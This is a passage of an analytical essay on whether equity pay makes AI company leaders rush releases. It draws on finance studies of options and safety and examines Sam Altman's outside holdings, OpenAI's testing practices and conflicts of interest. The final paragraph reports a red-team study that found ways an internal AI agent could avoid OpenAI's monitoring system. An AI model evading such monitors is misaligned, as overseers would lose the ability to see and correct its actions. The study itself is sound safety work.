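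The commitments don't make a delay impossible. Anthropic's revenue had risen by almost half in a single quarter, so the comparison with a year of revenue at the July-to-September rate is pessimistic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also had about $131 billion on hand. A company in that position could survive a few slow months. The pressure would be much harder to resist if growth stopped for a year or two, or if a pause affected every model that Anthropic sold.

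### What leaders can still choose

People who think the leader's own incentives matter reply that leaders create much of this pressure. Anthropic chose to reserve computing power until 2045. According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that if Anthropic reserved too little, it could lose customers to competitors, and if it reserved too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. He said the company planned around a case near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning it expected to do better about nine times out of ten. A more cautious leader could have planned around an even worse case, which would have made it easier to pause.

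Anthropic also rents computing power on short contracts, which are easier to end but cost significantly more. It spent $5.0 billion on them from July to September. Rijo reports that Anthropic named this spending as one of two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The other was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. A leader can decide how much to pay for the freedom to slow down, and one who owns a large stake personally bears part of the cost.

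Leaders also decide how to pay their staff. The argument that a start-up can offer only equity was reasonable for OpenAI in 2019, but it is weaker for a company with $131 billion on hand, which could pay more of its salaries in cash. Leaders can choose when employees may sell their shares, and can avoid a major release just before a sale. OpenAI quickly backed down over its exit agreements, which suggests that those terms were never necessary to run the business. Anthropic's founders have given staff some formal power. Mowshowitz notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

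A popular leader may also be able to change what the staff want, which makes staff pressure a weaker excuse for them than for a leader the staff barely know. Weiss observes that some chief executives have far more influence than their legal powers suggest, because investors, customers and employees would follow them elsewhere. Altman clearly had that influence in November 2023. If 700 people were prepared to leave for Microsoft with him, many of them would probably have accepted a three-month delay if he had said it was necessary.

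This reply is more convincing about future decisions than about past ones. A founder who gives up shares may then sign a smaller computing contract, but any contract already signed still has to be paid for, by the founder or a successor. A leader who commits to less computing than rivals do may also end up with fewer customers and weaker models, which would make it hard to keep engineers who want to work on the best models.

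## Does equity pay make executives take more safety risks? Evidence from other industries

Nobody has yet measured how much a leader's own shares add to the pressure that staff, investors and suppliers put on an AI company. Older industries offer better data, because listed American companies must disclose what they pay their chief executives, and regulators record many product recalls and workplace injuries. Much of the research on these industries concerns stock options, which create different incentives from ordinary shares.

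### Why an option holder may gamble when a shareholder would not

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. Its chief executive could own 10,000 shares, or could instead hold options to buy 10,000 shares at $100 each, which expire at the end of the year. Waiting for a product to pass its safety tests would keep the share price at $100. Rushing the launch would be equally likely to raise the price to $130 or, if the product hurts people, cut it to $60.

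| Outcome | Share price | Owner of 10,000 shares | Holder of 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | $100 | No change | No change |
| Rushed launch succeeds | $130 | Gains $300,000 | Gains $300,000 |
| Rushed launch fails | $60 | Loses $400,000 | No change |
| Average for a rushed launch | $95 | Loses $50,000 | Gains $150,000 |

The rushed launch makes the company less valuable on average, so the shareholder would wait. The option holder would launch, because they would gain as much as the shareholder if it succeeded and lose nothing if it failed.

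This difference shrinks once the share price is far above the exercise price, the fixed price at which the holder can buy. Musk's older SpaceX options, for example, were already worth about $34 each when the company valued its shares at $42.40. A $10 fall in the share price would have cost him $10 per option, or 29% of the option's value, while a shareholder would have lost the same $10 per share, or 24%. A cautious executive whose wealth is mostly in such options may therefore want to take fewer risks. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, call this the magnification effect, a term they take from the economist Stephen Ross. Because it works against the temptation to gamble, we can't tell from theory alone whether options will increase or reduce risk-taking.

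Some shares also behave like options. If shares vest only when a company reaches a target, the executive gets nothing from them whether the company misses narrowly or badly. Musk's restricted shares from March 2026 work this way. If he was going to miss a target anyway, he would lose nothing on the shares tied to it if a gamble failed, although the shares he already owns would fall in value.

Finance researchers use two measures to separate these effects. Delta is how much an executive's wealth changes when the share price moves by 1%. Vega is how much that wealth changes when the share price starts to swing more widely. Ordinary shares usually have a delta but almost no vega, while options near their exercise price have both.

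### Options and product recalls

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, of the University of Notre Dame, studied 386 chief executives between 2004 and 2011. All ran listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees food, medicines and medical devices. The researchers measured the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years, then checked whether the company recalled a product in the following year. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that recalls were more likely when executives received more of their pay as options. According to Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. A 10% chance of a recall, for example, would rise to about 13.5%.

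Because the researchers measured pay before recalls, the recalls can't have caused the pay. But boards may give more options to executives they expect to launch many new products, and new products probably fail more often than old ones. A recall is also an imperfect sign of carelessness, since a careful company may withdraw a product that a careless one would keep selling.

The link was weaker for long-serving executives, and founders were "more or less immune" to it. The researchers suggested that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. They did not study restricted shares, but Adam Wowak thought these arguably gave executives a better balance of incentives, because stockholders lose money when a gamble fails.

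*Swinging for the fences*, an earlier study by Sanders and Hambrick, looked at shareholders' gains and losses. According to its abstract, options prompt executives to make bets that are not only larger but also more varied in their results. BYU News reports that where options made up at least half of the chief executive's pay, 10.1% of companies had big losses and only 6.8% had big gains. Options therefore seem to have encouraged some gambles that were bad even for investors, although investors can lose money without any danger to the public.

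### Options, shares and workplace violations

Research on workplace offences compares options with shares more directly. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) studied 1,916 American companies between 2000 and 2018, matching chief executives' pay with official penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking safety or labour law. It compared each company with itself in different years, so permanent differences between companies, such as more dangerous factories, could not explain the results.

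Vega measures how much a chief executive gains from larger swings in the share price, and delta measures how much they gain from a rise. When vega was one standard deviation higher, the company had 6.7% more workplace violations. Delta had no detectable link with violations. Chircop and colleagues traced the link with vega to heavier workloads and to cuts in spending, including spending on safety.

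The effect is small. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so a 6.7% increase means about one more violation per company every 37 years. The increase was also only just statistically significant. Executives with a high vega usually had a high delta too, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so the result for delta doesn't prove that shares are harmless. Inspectors also miss some violations, and a company that cuts its safety staff may get better at hiding them.

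### What happened when options became expensive

A change in accounting rules gave researchers something close to an experiment. Before 2005, an American company could grant options at the current share price and report no expense. The new rule, FAS 123R, made companies deduct the options' estimated value from their profits. Many companies then granted fewer options for a reason unrelated to how risky their business was.

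Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimated that the share of chief executives' pay made up of options fell by about 17 percentage points. The companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut options most. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that these companies became more cautious, as they should have if options had been driving risky decisions. Most had replaced options with restricted shares, bonuses and other long-term awards, so executives still gained from a higher share price, although vega (how much their wealth rises with share-price volatility) fell sharply.

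Other researchers studied the same change and did find an effect. Chircop and colleagues compared companies in the top and bottom thirds by option costs, before and after the rule, and report that the change reduced both the number and the severity of workplace violations. Oil and gas companies that had paid their chief executives in options began buying much more protection against price changes, according to *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* reports that some executives became too cautious for their shareholders' good when nothing replaced the options they had lost.

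These differences may come partly from what each study measured. A company's total risk depends on its debts, products and markets, so the effect of a change in one kind of decision can be too small to detect. Hedging and workplace safety are narrower measures, and managers can change them more easily. If this explains the differences, a study of AI companies should measure decisions about testing and release rather than share price volatility.

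Shue and Townsend point out two problems with using the 2005 rule change to test the effect of options. Many companies replaced options with shares that vested only if the executive met a target, which created similar incentives. The rule also applied to every company at once, so there were no unaffected companies for comparison.

### Option grants on a timetable

Shue and Townsend looked for increases in option grants that came at different times for different companies. They used pay data from 1992 to 2010 for chief executives at about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies, many of which set grants for about two years at a time.

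Shue and Townsend's first method used companies that granted options of the same total value each year within a cycle, then usually raised that value sharply when a new cycle began. If earlier cycles had started in 1990 and 1992, they predicted another jump in 1994. They used the predicted date even if the real one differed, because an executive might have negotiated an early increase just before a risky project. If risk rose at the predicted dates, the larger option grants were the likely cause.

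The second method compared two kinds of pay plan. Suppose one chief executive receives 100,000 options every year, while another receives $1 million worth. If share prices double across their industry, the first executive's next grant is worth twice as much, but the second executive gets half as many options, still worth $1 million. Neither executive caused the industry's rise, so any extra risk the first one takes is probably due to the larger grant.

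Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options made the company's share price between 2.8% and 4.2% more volatile. This is the best evidence that options can cause executives to take more risk, because the two methods depend on different assumptions and are unlikely to fail in the same way.

Most of the added risk came from borrowing. The estimated effect of options on investment was modest and generally too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There were signs of a stronger overall effect in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change a company's risk.

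Extra debt can still endanger people. *The Effects of Firm Financing on Workplace Safety* finds that injury rates rise with a company's debt and after an unexpected shortage of cash. This is probably because companies short of money spend less on safety. A long contract for computing power commits an AI company to similar fixed payments. A leader with incentives to make large bets might therefore weaken safety by signing such a contract, years before deciding when to release a model.

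### Bank executives before the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis was a rare disaster that hit executives with large stakes in their companies. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, measured the holdings of 95 bank chief executives at the end of 2006. The median executive had $35.6 million of shares and options, and such holdings were typically about eight times annual pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz then followed the banks' share prices from July 2007 to December 2008.

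Banks whose leaders had the most to lose did worse during the crisis, which is evidence against the idea that owners protect their companies from disaster. A bank's return during the crisis was 9.6 percentage points lower when the amount its executive gained from a 1% rise in the share price was one standard deviation higher. Banks whose executives had more options did no worse than others. The chief executives did not sell their shares in advance, which suggests that they had not seen the crisis coming.

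The result depends on how Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the executive's stake. When they used the percentage of the bank that the executive owned, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. They also studied only one crisis, and banks with wealthy leaders may have differed from other banks in ways the researchers did not measure.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined a longer period at two banks that collapsed, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. The man who led Bear Stearns until January 2008 received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak. Lehman's chief executive lost about $931 million on his shares. These losses seem to show that neither man had a financial reason to take excessive risks.

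But both banks' leaders had been taking money out for years. Bebchuk and colleagues added up what the top five executives at each bank received between 2000 and 2008.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings in 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
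| Total taken out | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

Investors who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money, while both teams of executives made large net gains. No executive had to return a bonus when the profits it was based on disappeared.

The two papers disagree mainly about what the facts imply. Executives who had already made large profits still held a great deal of stock when the crisis began, and they did not expect to lose it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the executives did what they believed shareholders wanted. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that regular stock sales and bonuses gave executives a reason to favour short-term results, even if they actually made their decisions because they failed to see the risks. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the view that pay drove the risk-taking the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis".

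The banks weaken the case for equity under either reading, because a stake of almost $1 billion did not make a leader cautious enough to save the company. They only partly support the case against equity, because a leader who sincerely misjudged the danger might have done so without owning any shares.

### Pressure that doesn't depend on the leader's shares

Companies can also endanger people to meet profit forecasts. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that the workplace injury rate was about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at other companies (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). About one worker in 24 was injured, compared with one in 27 at the other companies, according to OHS Insider. The data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 (*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*,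 MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017).

Among companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending or increased output per worker. Caskey and Ozel infer that managers saved money on training and supervision, and that employees worked faster or longer. A chief executive without shares could still make these choices to keep the job or avoid embarrassment. The comparison can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, but financial weakness alone is an unlikely explanation, since companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that narrowly met them.

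The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Investor attention can also help. Companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, according to *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, and their managers discuss safety more often on calls with investors. The stock market's effect on caution may therefore depend on whether investors can see the harm as well as the profit.

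Equity for ordinary staff seems to affect safety differently from options for the chief executive. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* reports that options for ordinary staff reduce injuries, perhaps because staff stay longer and cooperate more. Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations (2024) estimated that workplaces with employee share ownership plans had 9% to 13% fewer safety incidents. The argument that staff with shares push a company towards danger could still hold for AI companies. Factory workers who take care protect themselves and the people beside them, but AI researchers who hurry a release mostly endanger strangers, so their shares give them less reason to be careful.

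A leader's power and background are also linked to workplace safety. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* used 31,924 yearly records from individual workplaces and found fewer injuries at companies whose chief executives held more formal power. It suggests that executives personally value a good safety record and that power lets them spend money on it. Claims Journal (2026) describes research on more than 500 chief executives in which those who had lived through severe natural disasters as children ran safer workplaces. Both findings are correlations, but they are evidence against the assumption that every leader who wants power will use it to move faster.

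### Companies that a foundation owns

Removing one leader's equity leaves the other owners' profit motive in place. Some founders go further and give a charitable foundation control of the company, which is rare in the United States but more common in Europe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research finding that such companies are fairly profitable. Scholars also think that a foundation can help a company resist short-term pressure and keep to its mission.

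According to the research, some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from taking over. But foundation-owned companies also seem to do best when those directors identify strongly with their role as "virtual owners", and it is hard to achieve both. According to the Harvard chapter, Anthropic's trustees were unlikely to develop this attachment because they served one-year terms and two had already left.

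Profits and loyalty to a mission are not measures of safety. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already successful and needs little outside money, and AI laboratories are in the opposite position. Executives can still own shares in a company that a foundation controls, as Brockman does in OpenAI.

Chircop and colleagues found that companies with more workplace violations were also more profitable. If cutting corners raises profits, a charity that depends on the company's profits also has a reason to tolerate it.

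### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The results for options don't transfer easily to leaders who mostly hold ordinary shares. In these studies, chief executives took more risk when they could gain from success without losing much from failure. Brockman and Anthropic's founders would lose a great deal of money if their companies' shares fell. The evidence is therefore only a weak reason to expect that removing such shares would make a leader more careful about accidents of ordinary size.

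In a very large accident, however, limited liability caps a shareholder's loss, much as the exercise price caps an option holder's, so an ordinary share can reward a gamble as an option does. Fahlenbrach and Stulz make a similar point about banks with large debts.

Most of the executives in these studies were hired managers, while many AI leaders founded their companies and are already rich. In the recall study, options had little effect on founders' behavior. Wealth may also make some people more cautious. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes research in which executives took fewer risks once their options had become very valuable. An AI founder with billions to lose might do the same.

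However, founders may misjudge the danger more often than hired managers do. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many start-ups, along with the "winner's curse", the tendency for the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and then find that the prize was worth less than expected. Suppose five laboratories estimate the risk of the same kind of model, and each makes an honest error. The one that most underestimates the risk is likely to release its model first. This can happen without equity, and removing equity would not correct the estimate.

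Leaders can also keep shares mainly to retain control of their company, rather than for money. Jiang and Fos studied chief executives who faced a contested vote over control of their companies, according to Columbia Business School. Before the date that determined who could vote, these executives stopped selling the shares they got by exercising options, and became five times as likely to exercise options and keep the shares. They valued the shares at up to 20% more than the market did. Researchers who treated every share as a financial incentive would count some of this desire for control as a desire for profit.

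Injuries and recalls happen every year, so executives can learn their consequences. The worst AI accidents would have no precedent, which makes the banking crisis a better comparison than food recalls. Bank owners with large stakes neither foresaw that crisis nor avoided it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because banks had decades of earlier crises to learn from and governments were ready to protect their depositors.

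None of these studies measured how executives behave when a rival is weeks away from the same product. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that the closeness of the race matters. Injuries were most common when a company barely reached its target, and less common when it beat the target easily or missed it. An AI company with a long lead has time for another month of tests, and one that is far behind gains little by skipping them. The temptation to skip tests is greatest when two companies are almost level, because a small cut in testing can then decide which of them launches first.

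### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study of AI companies would need records of individual release decisions. For each major model, researchers would have to know when risk evaluators received the finished version, how much more time the evaluators asked for and whether the leader granted it. They would also need the dates of rivals' launches, any unresolved warnings, any harm discovered later, and the leader's shares, options, exercise prices, vesting dates and outside holdings. Securities filings contain some of the financial details for listed companies, but only the companies have most of the safety records. A regulator could collect both confidentially.

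Researchers could use schedules set in advance, as Shue and Townsend did, to test whether the prospect of selling shares makes AI company leaders hurry. Leaders' equity vests on dates that companies fix years ahead, and insiders usually have to wait a set period after a stock-market listing before they can sell. If the prospect of selling does make leaders hurry, refusals of evaluators' requests should be more common just before those dates than just after. Share sales organized by private companies would be a poorer test, because a company can time one to follow a successful launch.

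The small number of companies would limit what such a study could detect. Suppose leaders normally refuse 20% of requests for more time, but refuse 40% when a chance to sell shares is near. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 decisions made near a chance to sell and 80 made at other times. If the refusal rate rose only to 30%, they would need about 290 in each group. Six companies that each released eight major models a year would produce 240 decisions in five years, enough to detect the rise to 40% but not the rise to 30%. Researchers would need more decisions than these estimates suggest, because decisions by the same leader tend to be similar.

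The timetable would also show only how leaders respond to a chance to sell. To test whether ownership biases judgement, a company could randomly assign some new risk evaluators to receive shares and others cash of equal value. It would then give both groups the same test results, with the model's name removed, and ask whether the model was safe to release. If the evaluators with shares approved more releases, the shares would be the likely cause, because the groups were assigned at random.

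## Does a leader without shares act differently? Sam Altman at OpenAI

Sam Altman's time at OpenAI is a rough test of how shares affect an AI leader's judgement. Measuring the effect properly would require data on hundreds of release decisions. Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 without directly owning any of it, while it has grown from a small laboratory into a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If shares were the main source of commercial pressure on a leader, he should have felt little of it. The test is also imperfect because Altman has other financial interests that depend partly on OpenAI.

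### What "no equity" means

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman how much money he made. According to Fox News, Altman replied that OpenAI paid him enough to have health insurance and that he had no equity in the company, and said, "I'm doing this because I love it."

Altman owned no shares in his own name, but he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, which he used to run. The technology writer Gruber (2026), citing one unnamed source, puts Y Combinator's holding at about 0.6% of OpenAI. That would be worth just over $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Nobody has published the size of Altman's part. If he owned 1% of Y Combinator's holding, his part would be worth about $51 million, and an early release that raised OpenAI's value by 2% would make him about $1 million richer. The same release would make a leader with a 3.5% stake in OpenAI about $600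 million richer.

Altman once had a second indirect stake, through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in a December 2024 podcast interview that he had got rid of it.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman about his Senate answer while cross-examining him in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest under oath. Tech Brew reports that his lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination. The stake was probably too small to influence a release date. But a senator who asks about pay wants to know what might sway the witness, and Altman could have disclosed the stake in one more sentence.

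Altman's salary gives him almost no reason to hurry either. He received $73,546 in 2022 and $76,001 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). For 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists $65,638, plus $48,036 in other compensation. Four of the charity's outside directors, who worked about five hours a week, each received at least $140,000 that year.

Robison reports that Altman took no shares at first because OpenAI wanted most of its board to have no financial interest in the company. Holding no shares also kept him eligible, under the 2019 recusal rule, for the votes that mattered most to safety. According to Bloomberg, he testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million of his own money when it started and later gave employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that".

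In September 2024, OpenAI was reportedly considering giving Altman 7% of the company. It was then raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, so the stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion. Altman told staff that there were no plans for a "giant equity stake", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If he had received 7% and later share issues had not diluted it, his stake would have been worth $87.5 billion by November 2026.

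OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 would have been an obvious time to give Altman shares. Current and former employees and investors owned 47% of the business, and the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft owned the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A year later, he confirmed that he still had no direct stake.

Altman has power that doesn't come from shares. He runs both the Foundation and the company, and he is one of the Foundation's eight directors. The other seven are independent. Molo asked him in court whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

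### Nine companies that have dealt with OpenAI

Altman has much more money in OpenAI's business partners than he is likely to have in OpenAI. Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued at the end of 2025. The table shows the five holdings for which Reuters reported an amount.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
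|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | About $1.7 billion | Agreements in 2024 and 2026 |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million | A commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | A commercial deal |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million at its 2024 listing | A $200 million data deal |

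The other four were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, which made AI devices; Software Applications, which makes AI software; and Formation Bio, a pharmaceutical company.

Altman's three largest stakes add up to about $2.6 billion. Forbes estimates his whole fortune at $4 billion, so well over half of it appears to be in companies with OpenAI deals. A larger deal does not necessarily earn him more. If the $10 billion contract doubled the value of Cerebras, he would make $3.2 million, while a 1% rise in the value of Helion would make him $17 million.

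### Helion

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and became its chairman that year. In 2021 he put in $375 million of his own money, and he now owns about a third of the company, according to GeekWire. Helion has no revenue, and nobody has shown that fusion can produce power commercially. The company's value therefore depends on what investors expect, so a famous future customer is especially useful to it.

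In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. A 2024 agreement between the companies gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in the future. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 while the two companies explored a larger deal. He testified that he knew of a second agreement that month but not its details, and that OpenAI had never bought power from Helion.

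Altman said he had been "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the 2024 agreement. When Molo asked what this meant in practice, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It did not cover suggesting Helion or recommending it to the decision-makers. It also did not change the rest of his job. He said a huge percentage of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing an energy company.

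Stepping out of the final vote is a sensible rule for a director who rarely deals with the supplier, but it is less effective for a chief executive. Other staff know what he owns and what he would like, and he may decide their next promotion. His absence also leaves other people with conflicts of interest to take part in the decision, such as Greg Brockman, who also invested in Helion and owns a percentage of Altman's family fund.

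The House Oversight Committee (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's previous value. The proposal alarmed some employees. Some reportedly avoided an online channel set up to discuss the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

At that price, Altman's stake would have been worth about $11 billion, a gain of more than $9 billion. The gain alone would have been almost as much as the value of the 7% stake in OpenAI described in the 2024 reports. He could have turned this paper gain into cash only if other investors had accepted the new price. But OpenAI would have set that price with its own money, at the suggestion of Altman, who stood to gain the most from it.

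Altman testified that he disclosed his conflicts fully and recused himself where appropriate. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he had recused himself from a potential deal and left Helion's board so that the companies could explore working together.

### Reddit

Altman was more directly involved in OpenAI's dealings with Reddit. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay to use Reddit's content. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public earlier that year, so a 10% rise in the share price would have made him about $60 million.

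Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading these negotiations. Altman replied that the deal arose from mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best. He said other people were in the room and the board had to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

The arrangement was open, and Altman may well have been the best person to settle the dispute. But most people would not call it recusal when someone negotiates a deal and leaves only the approval to others. His lack of OpenAI shares also made the conflict worse. If OpenAI paid Reddit an extra $10 million, a chief executive who owned 7% of OpenAI would bear $700,000 of the cost. Altman would bear almost none of it, and as a Reddit shareholder he would gain from the higher price.

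### The Oversight Committee's letter

On 8 May 2026, four days before Altman testified, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent him a letter about these conflicts. The committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies they own. It asked OpenAI for a briefing by 22 May, along with its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and documents about the audit committee that reviews its leaders' conflicts.

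OpenAI created the audit committee after Altman's brief removal in November 2023. The Oversight Committee's letter repeats reporting that the earlier board knew too little about his investments to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. On 12 May, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, to examine OpenAI's documents before any listing. The commission declined to comment.

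Neither request is a finding that Altman did anything wrong, and the Oversight Committee relied on press reports for most of its facts. The committee was also concerned about possible misuse of charitable money, not safety. Paying fair prices to companies Altman owns would not prevent him from releasing a dangerous model.

OpenAI's charity reported in its 2024 tax return that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, required its leaders to disclose their interests each year and regularly enforced compliance. It also reported no business with its officers or with companies they control, which the form defines by a 35% threshold. The return contains no information about Helion, in which Altman holds a stake of about a third. That stake appears to fall just below the threshold, and the charity's answer covers only its own transactions, while the business does most of the spending.

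### What the outside holdings reward

These investments give Altman a reason to want OpenAI to grow, but a narrower one than shares would, because he gains when OpenAI spends money on certain things, whether or not the spending makes it more profitable. For example, if OpenAI overpaid Helion for electricity, Helion's owners would gain and OpenAI's shareholders would lose.

The formula from earlier sections shows when this might affect safety. Let *O* be the amount by which an early release raises the value of a leader's outside holdings. A leader without shares then releases the model early if

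*O* + *B* > *cH*

In the running example, a leader without shares releases the model only if power and status (*B*) are worth more than $500 million to them. Suppose the release also raises Helion's value by 1%, because investors expect OpenAI to need more electricity. The gain on the leader's outside holdings (*O*) is then $17 million, so power and status need to be worth only $483 million. The outside holdings would change the decision only in the narrow range where *B* is between $483 million and $500 million.

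Altman's outside investments matter more for decisions about OpenAI's growth than for decisions about any single model. Suppose OpenAI considers halting the expansion of its data centres for two years while it works on safety, and Helion's value falls by 30% as a result. Altman would lose about $510 million. A leader with those holdings could accept a delay to any single model and still resist a long pause. Helion's value doesn't depend on OpenAI alone, though, because it has other prospects, including a contract to supply Microsoft with power from 2028.

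Stripe and Retro Biosciences are even less connected to the pace of AI development. A month of extra testing would hardly change how many people use Stripe to pay for things. So if Altman hurried a release, these investments were probably not the reason.

### Decisions that favoured speed

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because this amount was fixed, it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI grew, falling to 2% if the company's computing power rose tenfold.

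Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

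Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. That may be a reasonable way to organise safety research, but it doesn't explain why the company had refused the team's requests for chips. Those refusals are some of the clearest evidence that OpenAI put commercial work first.

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google's developer conference in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

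The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had been giving testers less time with new models since GPT-4. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One tester said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

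This comparison is more useful than most because it follows one leader over time. Altman had no direct stake in either period, so a change in his shares can't explain why testing became shorter. Automation probably explains part of the reduction. Competition is a likely explanation for the rest, since OpenAI had no close rival when it began testing GPT-4 in 2022 and had several by 2025.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR,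 an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't verify this without seeing what the researchers sent. Even if the researchers broke a reasonable rule, their colleagues may now hesitate to take a concern to an evaluator. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

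### Decisions that favoured caution

OpenAI has also delayed products. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download and run, saying that it needed more safety tests and that OpenAI could not take it back once it was out. OpenAI released it a few weeks later. The company was giving the model away, so the delay cost it little revenue.

In September 2026 Altman backed Dario Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down. The same month he ruled out a stock-market listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety and alignment, according to Stan (2026). OpenAI had filed preliminary papers for a listing three months earlier (AP, 2026), so he was giving up a plan already under way.

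His lack of shares may have made a difference here. A 7% stake in OpenAI would have been worth tens of billions of dollars, and a listing would have made it easier to sell. SpaceX and Anthropic, whose leaders own shares, went ahead with their listings. But Altman had other possible reasons to wait. State officials had just asked the regulator to examine his investments, and OpenAI could still raise money privately, as it did in November. Dina reports that he also told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, though he did not say by how much.

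The most substantial safety measure concerns the AI agents that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI monitors these agents for dangerous behaviour, and it gave two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

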